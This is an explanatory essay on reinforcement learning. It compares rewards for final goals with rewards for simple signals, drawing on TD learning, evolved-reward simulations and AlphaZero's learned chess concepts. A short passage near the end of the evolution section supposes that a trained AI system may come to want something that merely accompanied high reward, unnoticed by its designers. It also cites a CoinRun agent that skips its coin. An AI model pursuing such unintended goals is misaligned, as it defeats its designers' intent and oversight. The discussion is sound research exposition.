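# Rewarding the final goal or rewarding simple signals: two models of how agents come to have goals

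## Reward, value and the two designs

Reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence with roots in the psychology of animal learning, studies agents that learn by trial and error from reward. The reward is a number that rates what has just happened to the agent, and the agent gradually changes its behavior to get more of it. Reward can be assigned in two very different ways. It can depend on the final goal, as when a chess program gets 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every move before the end. It can also depend on simple signals, as in an infant, who finds warmth, sweet milk and relief from pain rewarding from birth. Twenty-five years later, the same person may want above all to become a surgeon, although no nerve ending detects whether someone is a surgeon.

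The chess program has a *top-level reward*, which comes only with the final outcome its designer cares about. The infant has *primitive rewards*, which psychologists call primary rewards. Simple signals trigger them, and they are in place before any learning. The infant's "designer" is shorthand for natural selection. Both agents end up pursuing things that nobody listed at the start, such as a safe king or a career. The question is which design better explains how this happens in animals and machines, and which is better to build.

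### How value spreads back from a reward

A *state* is the situation the agent is in, such as a position on the board, and an *action* is something it can do there. The *reward function* is the rule that turns what happens into a number. A *policy* is the agent's way of choosing an action in each state.

Since reward often comes late, the agent has to reckon with sums. If the next steps bring rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the *discounted return* is

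G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes a distant reward count for less than a near one. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there onward under its policy. The *value function*, V, is the agent's learned estimate of it.

One way to learn V is to wait until the end, see the return and adjust the estimate. The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* contrasts this with a quicker way, using the example of a driver who leaves the office expecting to be home in 30 minutes. After 25 minutes the driver is still stuck on the highway and expects to need another 25. The new total of 50 is reason to correct the first estimate before the driver gets home. In 1988 the computer scientist Richard Sutton gave the first formal results on methods of this kind. They learn from the difference between successive predictions, whereas older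 methods used the difference between a prediction and the final outcome.

The simplest version works as follows. When the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, it computes the *prediction error*

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and then shifts its estimate for s by a fraction α of that error, the learning rate:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Suppose an agent moves through a corridor with three rooms, A, B and C, to a goal after C. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the trip, and nothing else earns a reward. The discount is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5, and all values start at zero. On the first trip there is no error at A or B, because the agent expected no reward and got none. The step from C to the goal gives an error of 1, so V(C) rises to 0.5. On the second trip the step from B to C gives an error of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so V(B) rises to 0.225. V(A) stays at zero until the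 third trip.

| After trip | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.253 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| 10 | 0.766 | 0.890 | 0.999 |
| In the limit | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

On the second trip, the step from B to C earned no reward but still produced a positive error, which strengthens behavior in this kind of learner. If A also had a door to an empty closet, an agent that chooses by value would now learn to skip it and go to B, then C. B and C have become intermediate goals, although the designer specified only the final goal. According to *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025), modelers commonly treat states with high reward as end goals and states with high value as subgoals. Animals show something similar when they work for a *conditioned reinforcer*, a once neutral stimulus that experimenters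 have paired with food.

However, B and C are still only means to the goal. Suppose the goal stops giving reward after the agent has learned the corridor perfectly. On the next trip only C loses value, from 1 to 0.5. B drops to 0.675 on the trip after that, and A starts to drop one trip later. The agent keeps heading for C for a while after the reason to go there is gone, but C, B and A lose their value in the same order in which they gained it.

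The example also shows a weakness. For each extra room between the start and the goal, the agent must complete one more trip before the first room has any value, so a corridor of fifty rooms takes fifty trips. Waiting for the final outcome would have worked better here, setting V(A) to 0.405 after one trip. Hybrid methods carry an error back over several steps at once, but none of these methods helps an agent that never reaches the goal.

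### Where the reward sits, and who makes the intermediate goals

Reward can come with the final outcome or with simple signals, and in either case the designer or the agent can make the intermediate goals. Describing the choice between the designs as "give the agent the real goal" or "give it subgoals" treats these two separate questions as one.

| Case | Where the reward sits | Who makes the intermediate goals |
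|---|---|---|
| Chess program with reward only for the result | Final outcome | The agent, through its value function |
| Chess program with extra reward for captured pieces (hand-shaped) | Final outcome and chosen steps | Largely the designer |
| Animal | Simple signals such as taste, warmth and pain | The agent, through learning |
| Curiosity-driven agent | Simple signals such as surprise | The agent, from events the designer marks as interesting |

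The first chess program is rewarded for the final goal and the animal for simple signals, but both form their own intermediate goals. This weakens two common arguments. Evidence that hand-picked steps mislead an agent does not count against primitive rewards as such, because nobody chose sweetness as a step toward a career. Evidence that an agent can find its own intermediate goals does not favor top-level reward, because infants, who learn from primitive rewards, find theirs too.

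In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Barto and Chentanez built a curiosity-driven agent that moves an eye and a hand around a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, buttons for music and a toy monkey. They hardwired only an interest in changes in light and sound. The first time such a change occurs, the agent starts to learn an *option* for it, which is a way of behaving over many steps until a stopping condition is met. The agent can later choose the option as if it were a single action. Causing the event again earns a reward in proportion to how poorly the agent predicted it. As the predictions improve, the reward fades and the agent moves on to something harder. The team then set a task that rewarded the agent only when the monkey cried out, which takes a sequence of 14 actions. Over 100 repetitions, the agent with these *intrinsic rewards* learned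 the task far faster than one that had only the final reward.

That was one small artificial room, and its list of interesting events happened to suit the task. The paper's more general point is that an animal's reward is produced inside its head, whereas the usual picture has reward arriving from the environment. A pat on the back is a reward only because the brain turns it into one. Singh and colleagues conclude that an agent should keep the same motivational system across problems, without an engineer having to redesign it for each task, as engineers do when they write one reward for backgammon and another for chess.

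### Can a single number express any goal?

Both designs assume that a single number is enough to express a goal. Sutton stated this assumption as the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that all that people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. The claim that maximizing reward is enough for intelligence goes further. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the hypothesis among the field's implicit assumptions and argues for relaxing it. By then, researchers had worked out a good deal about when the hypothesis holds.

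In 2021 Abel, Dabney and colleagues, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagined a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to a learner, Bob, by reward alone. They considered *Markov* reward functions, which depend on the agent's latest experience and ignore the history before it. These functions can express many tasks, but not every task in every environment. One they can't always capture is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any direction will do as long as the agent sticks to it.

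A case with two states and two actions shows why. The task is to choose a different action in each state. There are two ways to do this, and the reward must make both optimal. But then each action is optimal in each state, so choosing the same action in both states is also optimal, which the task forbids. Abel and colleagues drew random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and found some inexpressible tasks in nearly every setting they tried. They also supplied efficient algorithms that either find a suitable reward function or establish that none exists.

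Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, asked what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to be true of it. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over possible histories, including gambles between histories. A Markov reward function, together with a discount that may vary from step to step, can represent the goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four come from the classical theory of utility:

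- *Completeness*: there is a verdict on any two options, even if the verdict is indifference.
- *Transitivity*: preferences do not run in a circle.
- *Independence*: someone who prefers an apple to a banana still does so when each becomes one side of a coin flip with chocolate on the other.
- *Continuity*: for any option that ranks between a better and a worse one, some gamble on those two is exactly as good.

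They introduced the fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, themselves. It requires that putting the same experience before two possible futures can only shrink the gap in value between them, by a discount factor that depends on that experience. The two-state task breaks this axiom because how good an action is depends on what the agent did before. This is often easy to fix by having the state also record the relevant part of the past, so that an ordinary reward can express the task again.

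Goals with a hard limit are harder to express as a reward. Suppose an animal wants as much food as possible while keeping its average risk of death at or below 1% a day. A bold plan brings 10 units of food a day at 2% risk, and a careful plan brings 4 units at 1%. The careful plan is better because the bold one breaks the limit. Now suppose the animal must spend half its days at home, with no food and no risk. Following the bold plan on the other days gives an average of 5 units at 1% risk, while the careful plan gives 2 units at 0.5%, so the bold plan is now better. Mixing the same thing into both options has reversed the preference, which independence rules out, so no single reward that the animal maximizes on average can express exactly this goal.

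Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, take this to be the normal condition of living things. Body temperature, acidity and water balance have lethal limits, so the corresponding drives work more like constraints to satisfy than quantities to maximize. Hamidi and Deacon grant that having several drives at once proves nothing, because a fixed formula can merge them into one number. The argument from limits is good, though a steep penalty for risk may approximate those limits well enough in practice. Their weaker argument is that completeness fails because organisms in different niches, such as grass and grasshoppers, have no common ranking. But this compares different products of evolution, and a single grasshopper may still rank everything it can choose between.

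The formal results do not favor either top-level or primitive reward, because both are scalar rewards and face the same limits. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare reward to the syntax of a language. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own, and two different reward functions can express the same preferences over behavior. Even so, one may be much harder to learn from than the other. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) makes a similar practical objection, that no known way of splitting a value function into levels solves a sparse-reward problem on the scale of the adventure game Zelda. It proposes replacing reward functions with explicit goals and constraints.

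### Four tests

The two designs are easiest to compare on speed of learning. When the reward comes only at the end, as in the fifty-room corridor, the agent goes through long stretches with nothing to distinguish a good step from a bad one. Primitive rewards come early and often, but they only help the agent learn faster about things near them.

Chess is an unusually easy case for specifying a reward, because the designer cares about checkmate and a few lines of code can detect it. Nobody has a detector for a flourishing career or a well-run hospital. The theorem of Bowling and colleagues covers goals that a designer has for a learning agent, so a suitable reward may well exist, but something still has to compute it from the available signals.

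It is also uncertain what the agent ends up wanting. In the corridor, every learned goal was a means to the reward and stopped motivating the agent when the reward stopped. If people are built the same way, the surgeon's ambition is ultimately a means to warmth, food or some other primitive reward such as approval. If they are not, either some means must have become ends in themselves or there are more primitive rewards than there seem to be. The same uncertainty matters for the safety of machines, because a designer who chooses the reward has not chosen the goals the agent will have in new situations.

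The remaining test is how well the two designs fit animals and people. Temporal-difference learning itself has strong support here. *Updating dopamine reward signals* (2013) describes a task of several steps in which the activity of dopamine neurons in monkeys closely followed the prediction error, computed from the sum of future rewards. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) studied the mechanism by replacing natural rewards in a conditioning task with direct stimulation of dopamine fibers. The match is imperfect. For example, when a reward arrives early, the simplest version of the theory predicts a dip in dopamine activity at the usual time, but no dip appears. Even a perfect match would not show which design fits better, because the same error formula works with a reward for winning and with a reward for sugar. Choosing between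 them requires evidence about what triggers reward in the first place, and about what an animal or a person keeps pursuing when no primitive reward follows.

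## Simulated creatures whose best reward was not their fitness

Evolution determined what triggers reward in animals. Researchers can't rerun that process with live animals, but they can simulate a much simpler version. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) gave simulated creatures different reward functions, let each creature learn from its reward for a whole life, and compared how successful those lives were. The most successful creatures were not the ones rewarded for success itself.

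### Scoring a reward function by the lives it produces

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the same number measures how well the agent is doing and drives its learning. Singh and colleagues separated these two roles. *Fitness* is a score for a whole life and stands in for reproductive success, while reward is only the signal that the agent learns from along the way. The optimal reward function is the one whose learners reach the highest fitness on average:

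r* = arg maxᵣ Eₘ Eₕ [F(h)], with r ∈ R, m ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), m⟩

A history h is the full record of what one agent observed and did during its life, and F(h) is the fitness of that life. A(r) is an agent that learns from reward function r, and ⟨A(r), m⟩ is the distribution of lives it might lead in environment m. The inner average, Eₕ, is over those possible lives, which vary by chance. The outer average, Eₘ, is over the environments an agent might be born into, which occur with probabilities P. R is the set of reward functions the agent's makeup allows, and "arg max" gives the one with the highest average fitness.

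Suppose food lies to the left in half of all environments and to the right in the other half. A reward for moving left might produce a fitness of 10 in the first half and 0 in the second, while a reward for eating might produce 6 in both. The reward for eating is better because its average fitness is 6, compared with 5 for moving left. A good reward function captures what the environments have in common, and the agent has to learn what differs between them through its value function.

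R must also include the *fitness-based* reward function, which gives reward exactly when fitness rises and is the equivalent of top-level reward. The optimal reward function can never do worse than this one, because the search for the optimum includes it. The experiments investigated how much better the optimal function does and what else is worth rewarding.

### Thirst, boxes and worms

In the first experiment, the agent lives for 75,000 steps on a 6-by-6 grid, divided by walls into four connected rooms. One corner has food and another has water. These locations vary between environments but stay fixed during the agent's life. Fitness rises by one for each step on which the agent is not hungry, and a meal stops hunger for one step. Water adds no fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after drinking it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

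The agent used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state from prediction errors. Its reward could depend only on whether it was hungry and whether it was thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 such reward functions, each with the learning rate and amount of random exploration that suited it best.

The best reward function gave −0.01 for being hungry and −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, with large positive rewards for the rare moments after a meal. Thirst therefore reduced a hungry agent's reward by 0.04 per step, although the fitness function ignores thirst. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalized thirst, and only a narrow range of penalties worked well. With much larger penalties, the agents focused so much on avoiding thirst that they ate too little.

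In the second experiment the food is in two boxes. A closed box always contains food, but the food escapes one step after the agent opens the box, so the agent has to eat at once, while the box is half-open. An open box closes again with a probability of 10% per step. This time the search covered 54,000 reward functions. In a longer paper from 2010, for which Jonathan Sorg joined the team, Singh and colleagues list the winning values for lives in which food was available throughout:

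| State of the agent and the boxes | Best reward function | Best fitness-based reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Just ate, only one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 |
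| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 |

The best reward function makes opening a box rewarding in itself. Agents that used it ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both. Agents with the fitness-based reward mostly stayed near one box, waited for it to close, and opened it again. Running back and forth works better because an open box takes ten steps on average to close, and walking to the other box takes fewer. The researchers chose the closing rate to ensure this.

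The small negative numbers in the last column also matter. Adding a constant to every reward does not change which behavior is optimal, but it changes how an agent learns. The agent starts with value estimates close to zero. If hunger gives a small negative reward, whatever the agent tries first turns out worse than expected, so it tries something else. A reward function that gave zero for hunger lacked this push to explore and did far worse.

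In another version of the experiment, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The agents with the best reward function opened boxes anyway. When the food arrived, they started eating at nearly their full rate, while the agents with the fitness-based reward still had to learn that opening boxes led to food. Unlike Room C in the corridor example, which lost its value once the goal stopped giving reward, opening a box stays rewarding without any food because the reward for it is built into the agent from birth. Opening boxes is an end for these agents, even though the reward for it was selected only because opening boxes leads to food.

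The largest gap came in a third experiment. A bird lives for 10,000 steps on a 3 by 3 grid with three dead-end corridors, and a worm sits at the end of one of them. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird can see a worm only when it is on the same square. It builds a model of its world from experience and plans with that model at every step. Its reward could combine eating and novelty, where novelty means taking an action it has not taken recently in the same state.

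| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

With the fitness-based reward, the bird did much worse than one that moved at random. Its model treats the bird's current observation as the full state of the world, so the bird expects food where it has found food before. But the next worm is always somewhere else, so the bird gets stuck. The best reward function made the bird restless enough to keep searching, even though its model was still wrong.

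### What a reward can make up for

The bird would not have needed a reward for novelty if it could have remembered which corridors it had already checked. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested this idea directly in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. They argue that a reward different from the designer's goal helps when the agent is limited, and that how the reward should differ depends on the limitation.

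One agent in the worm world could see everything, including the worm, but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. Reaching a worm takes at most 8 steps of planning. At a depth of 0, the agent moved randomly under any reward. At depths between 0 and 8, the best mix of rewards for eating and novelty gave a large advantage over reward for eating alone, sometimes as large as two extra steps of planning. The advantage disappeared at a depth of 8 or more, because an agent that could plan all the way to the worm did as well as possible with reward for eating alone.

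Sorg and colleagues made a similar comparison over 200,000 steps for the bird that cannot see the worm. An agent that kept track of the corridors it had checked ate 0.115 worms per step. The forgetful bird with the best reward ate 0.075 per step, about 65% as many. When rewarded only for eating, the forgetful bird ate fewer than two worms in the entire run.

They also built a world with a dark room in the middle, where two squares gave the same reading on the agent's location sensor. With reward for food alone, the agent kept entering the room and coming out on the same side, because it expected to come out on the other side sometimes. The best reward function heavily penalized places where the agent's predictions kept failing, so the agent took the longer route around the room. It collected 0.0895 worms per step, compared with 0.0138 with reward for food alone and 0.0903 for the best possible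 route. The curiosity-driven agent in the playroom was rewarded for events it predicted badly, while this agent learned to avoid them. Which approach is better depends on whether the agent can learn from those events.

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that the advantage always disappears for an agent without limits, but they demonstrated this only for planning depth in the worm world. Singh and colleagues report a similar argument from economics. In 2006, Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels argued that an agent that fully understands cause and effect does best by maximizing its expected number of descendants, while an agent without that understanding does better if it values eating and sex for themselves.

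These worlds were tiny, and the researchers chose which features a reward could depend on. They included half-open boxes and novelty because they expected these to help. Two results reduce this concern. Sorg and colleagues also tried a standard test problem that they had not designed, in which an agent must swing up a two-part arm, and found that a reward for height sped up learning in all but the crudest version of the learner. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, returned to the world with food and water but replaced the exhaustive search with an evolving population of small programs. The evolved rewards beat the best one from the exhaustive search. When Niekum added irrelevant random numbers to the inputs, the evolving programs soon stopped using them.

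A more serious limitation is that finding a good reward function took many thousands of simulated lives in worlds like the one the agent would later face. Evolution could draw on that many lives, but an engineer who needs a robot to work the first time cannot. The experiments are good evidence that selection can favor primitive rewards over a reward for fitness, but weaker evidence that a person could write down the right primitive rewards in advance.

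### Letting rewards evolve

The idea of evolving an agent's sense of good and bad is older than the framework. In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated creatures that inherited two neural networks. One rated how good the current situation was and stayed fixed for life. The other chose actions and learned from whether the first network's rating improved. Populations that both evolved and learned were more successful than those that did only one. As Singh and colleagues note, this approach evolves secondary reward directly. The creatures were born with something like the value function that creatures in the grid worlds had to learn. Batali and Grundy argued in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* (1996) that learning can help an animal adapt only if the animal has an inborn way of judging its own actions, which must evolve together with the behavior it judges.

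In all the grid-world experiments, researchers calculated a fitness score and picked the winner. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024), selection happens through births and deaths instead. The simulation begins with 50 round creatures on a flat surface scattered with food. Eating adds energy, and living and moving use it up. A creature with more energy is more likely to have a child and less likely to die. The risk of death also rises with age. Each creature's reward is a weighted sum of the food it eats and the force of its movements. Children inherit the two weights with random changes, but they must learn how to behave from scratch.

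Both weights started near zero. After ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations, the weight on food was almost always positive, and usually above 4 on a scale from −10 to 10. The weight on movement became slightly negative in three of the five runs, where it acted like fatigue and saved energy. In the other two it became strongly positive, although this made the creatures waste energy. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that a reward for movement helps newborns, who have to find food before they have learned how. When food was very easy to get, the weights hardly evolved.

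Some of the evolved rewards were clearly bad for the creatures that had them. Kanagawa and Doya added a poisonous food that drained energy, and in most runs the creatures evolved a positive reward for eating it. They survived because their reward for normal food was larger. Describing evolution as an "arg max" thus overstates how well it optimizes. Hamidi and Deacon similarly argue that real organisms adapt well enough to get by and are also shaped by chance and by periods of weak selection. An animal's primitive rewards may therefore include some that never helped it.

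*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025) describes a simulation in which prey generally evolved a fear of predators, and more skillful hunters made the fear stronger. They evolved no fear of stationary pits, even though the pits were dangerous. Some prey evolved a positive reward for predators together with a social reward for other prey. In one pattern, a sociable group with little fear lived alongside a more fearful group, which later replaced it.

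*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes the opposite design, rewarding agents for the spread of their genes. In one version, an agent gets a reward for each living genotype related to its own, in proportion to how much the two match. This is top-level reward for an evolved creature. A simulator can calculate it, but no animal has an organ that could. Even in a simulation, an agent with a short life or little foresight may struggle to connect its actions with births and deaths that come much later.

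A reward can also be improved within an agent's lifetime instead of over generations. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010), Sorg, Lewis and Singh adjusted the reward function while the agent was learning, in small steps that improved the designer's objective. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups this method with later two-level methods, in which an outer process tunes the reward and an inner one learns from it. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) gives a general mathematical form of the problem, in which the inner learner reaches an optimal solution. The learners in the grid worlds fell well short of an optimal solution, which is why a different reward helped them.

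Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, removed the outer goal as well. In their system at Google DeepMind, one language model decides what kinds of new rewards to try, and another writes them as short programs. A new agent trains on each reward. The system keeps a reward only if the agent trained on it scores higher on it than every other agent in the population and than random behavior. This selects for rewards that are learnable and distinct, whether or not they are useful.

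Many of the resulting skills were useful anyway. Bolouri and colleagues chose ten tasks in a simulated card environment before evolution began and did not use them during evolution. Afterwards they trained a controller to switch between the evolved skills. After 10,000 rounds of practice, it outperformed agents trained from scratch on each task for 20,000 rounds. The comparison leaves out the computation needed to evolve the skills, so it supports this approach mainly where an agent will face many tasks and can reuse its skills.

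### From evolution to trained AI

People want food, sex, comfort and company. Hardly anyone wants as many copies of their genes as possible, and many people use contraception. The grid worlds help explain why. Their fitness-based reward was easy to learn from, because it came with every meal and the agent could detect it at once. Reproductive success takes decades to show and depends on causes that nobody understood for most of human history. Sex is more closely tied to it than childhood play is, but Singh and colleagues call both "merely predictors of evolutionary success". They conclude that intrinsic rewards, such as play, differ from more obviously useful ones, such as food, only in how far removed they are from fitness, with no sharp line between them.

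Some writers on AI safety treat this history as a warning. Evolution selected for gene copies and produced creatures that want other things. Training an AI system selects for high reward, so it might also produce a system that wants something that merely accompanied high reward during training. Its designers might not notice until the system faced a situation in which pursuing that thing no longer led to high reward.

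Another version of the analogy is about abilities. Evolution was slow, but it produced human learning, which soon changed what humans could do much faster than evolution did. On this view, AI training could likewise produce an inner process that improves far faster than the training itself, a jump known as the "sharp left turn". The alignment researcher Quintin Pope rejects this argument in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and evolution passes on only slight changes in the genes. In Pope's account, human abilities grew rapidly once culture began to carry learning from one generation to the next. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, adjusts a network's connections a little at a time and keeps the changes. Pope expects no similar jump because gradient descent never had the bottleneck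 that culture removed.

Pope concludes that forecasts of how fast AI will develop should not use evolution, even as an illustration. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, because the mechanism is never exactly the same. That is a fair objection to excluding evolution entirely, but it doesn't make evolution and AI development any more alike.

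The same difference partly weakens the warning about goals. Evolution could only adjust the genes that set up people's rewards and learning, not write a wish for descendants into an adult brain. People's wishes came from what they then lived through. When a company trains a network on a fixed reward, the training acts directly on the network that makes the decisions, which is more like one creature's lifetime of learning than the search that gave the creature its rewards. The comparison with evolution fits better when an outer process also searches for the reward, as in the grid worlds. There the agents pursued something other than the outer goal even when everything worked as planned, because that was how they scored best.

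Learning over a lifetime can also go wrong, because an agent can come to value things that led to reward where it learned but don't elsewhere. Evolution provides little evidence about how often this happens to a network trained directly on a top-level reward, but experiments with such networks can measure it.

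## Games rewarded only at the end: AlphaZero and CoinRun

DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess well enough to beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs. An agent trained on CoinRun, a simple video game, learned to run past the coin it was supposed to collect. Both agents got reward only at the end of the game, and for exactly what the designers wanted, so the difference between them must come from something other than the reward.

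### How one result reaches every move

Stockfish rated a chess position by adding up features that people had designed, such as material (the pieces each side has left), the mobility of the pieces and the safety of the king. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave AlphaZero only the rules. It played both sides of every training game and received a score at the end, from 1 for a win to −1 for a loss.

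A neural network with connection strengths θ takes in a position s and produces two things:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here p gives a probability for each possible move, and v, the agent's value function, predicts the final result.

Before each move, AlphaZero runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates many ways the game could continue. At each step, the search favors moves that the network gives a high probability, that have led to good positions so far, and that it has not yet tried often. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network rates it, and the rating counts toward the average for each move that led there. If a simulation reaches the end of the game, AlphaZero uses the actual result under the rules instead of a rating. After the search, it usually plays the move it tried most often.

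The network learns by reducing this error:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term moves the predicted result closer to the actual one. The second moves the network's move probabilities closer to π, the share of the search's simulations that went to each move. The third keeps the connection strengths small.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 10%, but the search finds that B leads to better positions and runs 600 of its 800 simulations through B. Training then pushes the probability of B toward 75%. If the network predicted a result of 0.2 and AlphaZero wins, training also pushes that prediction toward 1.

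AlphaZero learns values from the final result of each game, so a long game does not cause the delay seen in the fifty-room corridor. But a blunder in a won game also gets a score of 1. Averaging over many games reduces this problem, and the search reduces it further by comparing individual moves within a game.

Self-play keeps game results informative because the opponent is equally strong and improves at the same pace, so either side can win. A beginner that played only against Stockfish would lose every game, whether its moves were slightly bad or terrible.

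AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, or almost 2.9 billion positions counting repeats. It overtook Stockfish after four hours, although it needed 5,000 specialized processors to generate the games. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. The same algorithm learned Go and shogi (Japanese chess). *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with first showing that a game program can be both general and strong. An agent can evidently learn from sparse reward when it can practice this much in a perfect simulator.

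### Chess concepts that nobody rewarded

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, studied whether the network had developed concepts that human players use. They defined a concept as anything a formula can calculate from a position. A simple concept equals 1 if the player still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They took more complicated concepts, such as king safety, from Stockfish and wrote 116 of their own.

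For each concept, they trained a separate *probe* for every layer at many stages of the network's training. A probe is a simple formula fitted to predict the concept from the activity in one layer. They trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on other positions. If a probe does well on the trained network but poorly on the raw board and on an untrained network, training the network has made the concept easier to predict from its activity.

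In this experiment, many concepts were hard to detect until about 32,000 of the million training steps, then quickly became easier to detect. They included whether the player could capture the opponent's queen and whether the opponent threatened checkmate in one move. In a longer 2021 version of the study, McGrath and colleagues report that a probe could explain more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score after 64,000 steps. Other concepts, especially some about pawns, never became easy to detect.

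A network may contain information that it doesn't use. The team therefore also tested how well a few concepts predicted v, the network's own estimate of the result. They compared this with the moves it preferred:

| Training steps | Development |
|---|---|
| 10,000 to 30,000 | Material becomes important to the value estimate |
| 25,000 to 60,000 | Standard opening moves appear |
| 32,000 and later | King safety, threats and mobility become important |
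| About 128,000 | The relative values of the pieces settle near those that human players use |

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, compared versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training before seeing these measurements. The 16,000-step version often lost because it misjudged material, which the 32,000-step version evaluated accurately. The 64,000-step version was better at king safety and would sacrifice pieces for an attack, sacrifices that the 32,000-step version underestimated. The 128,000-step version was better at judging which attacks would fail, and it sometimes accepted the sacrificed pieces, defended and won.

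The sacrifices suggest that AlphaZero treated material as a means to winning. A program that pursued captures for their own sake would not give up pieces for an attack. This evidence also avoids a weakness of the probes, which can only show correlations, so a probe for king safety might be detecting something else that usually accompanies it.

The network also learned things that human players had not. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) compared the continuations AlphaZero chose with those its search rejected. They looked for patterns of network activity that were consistently stronger or weaker along the chosen line. According to a 2023 version of the paper, they first tested whether examples of each candidate concept could teach it to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which eliminated 97.6% of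 the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because those patterns were not distinctive enough of AlphaZero's games compared with human ones.

Four top grandmasters, a small sample, studied examples of the remaining concepts and afterwards chose AlphaZero's moves more often. In one example, most players would use a rook to press the attack on a weakened king, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on the king, yet it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. AlphaZero received no reward for regrouping itself and found this intermediate goal because of its effect on the game's result.

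AlphaZero's designers gave it a search procedure, but an agent can also learn to plan without one. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Probes could decode the agent's planned route and the planned paths of the boxes from its network. Changing this internal plan changed what the agent did, and the chess probes could not provide this kind of causal evidence. As the plans emerged during training, the agent also began to benefit from extra thinking time. Sokoban agents usually also get a small reward for each box they push onto a target, so this is not a pure case of top-level reward.

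### Is reward enough?

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, proposed with Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving to maximize reward. According to a lecture at McGill University, the motivation is that researchers usually give each ability its own problem, such as recognizing objects for perception or predicting the next word for language. This works well for each ability but makes the abilities hard to combine.

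Silver and his co-authors suggested that a single reward in a rich environment could produce all of these abilities. Their example is an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it may have to recognize pebbles, understand tides, use tools, persuade people to help and even build a company. AlphaZero is a small-scale example, since it learned about king safety from a reward for winning.

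The argument does not favor top-level reward over primitive reward. Picking up a round pebble is a simple event, and the original article applies the same reasoning to a squirrel whose reward might be less pain. The argument also shows only that an ability would help an agent get reward. The agent might still not discover that ability in a reasonable time, as the corridor example illustrated.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that a single reward can produce knowledge, imitation and some use of language. They object to combining everything an agent should care about into one number. Adding up weighted scores for each goal, for example, can exclude good compromises. Suppose one plan scores 10 on safety and 0 on speed, a second scores 0 on safety and 10 on speed, and a third scores 4 on both. With weights of one half, the first two plans each total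 5 and the balanced plan totals 4. Shifting weight toward either goal raises the total of one of the extreme plans and leaves the balanced plan at 4, so the balanced plan is never chosen.

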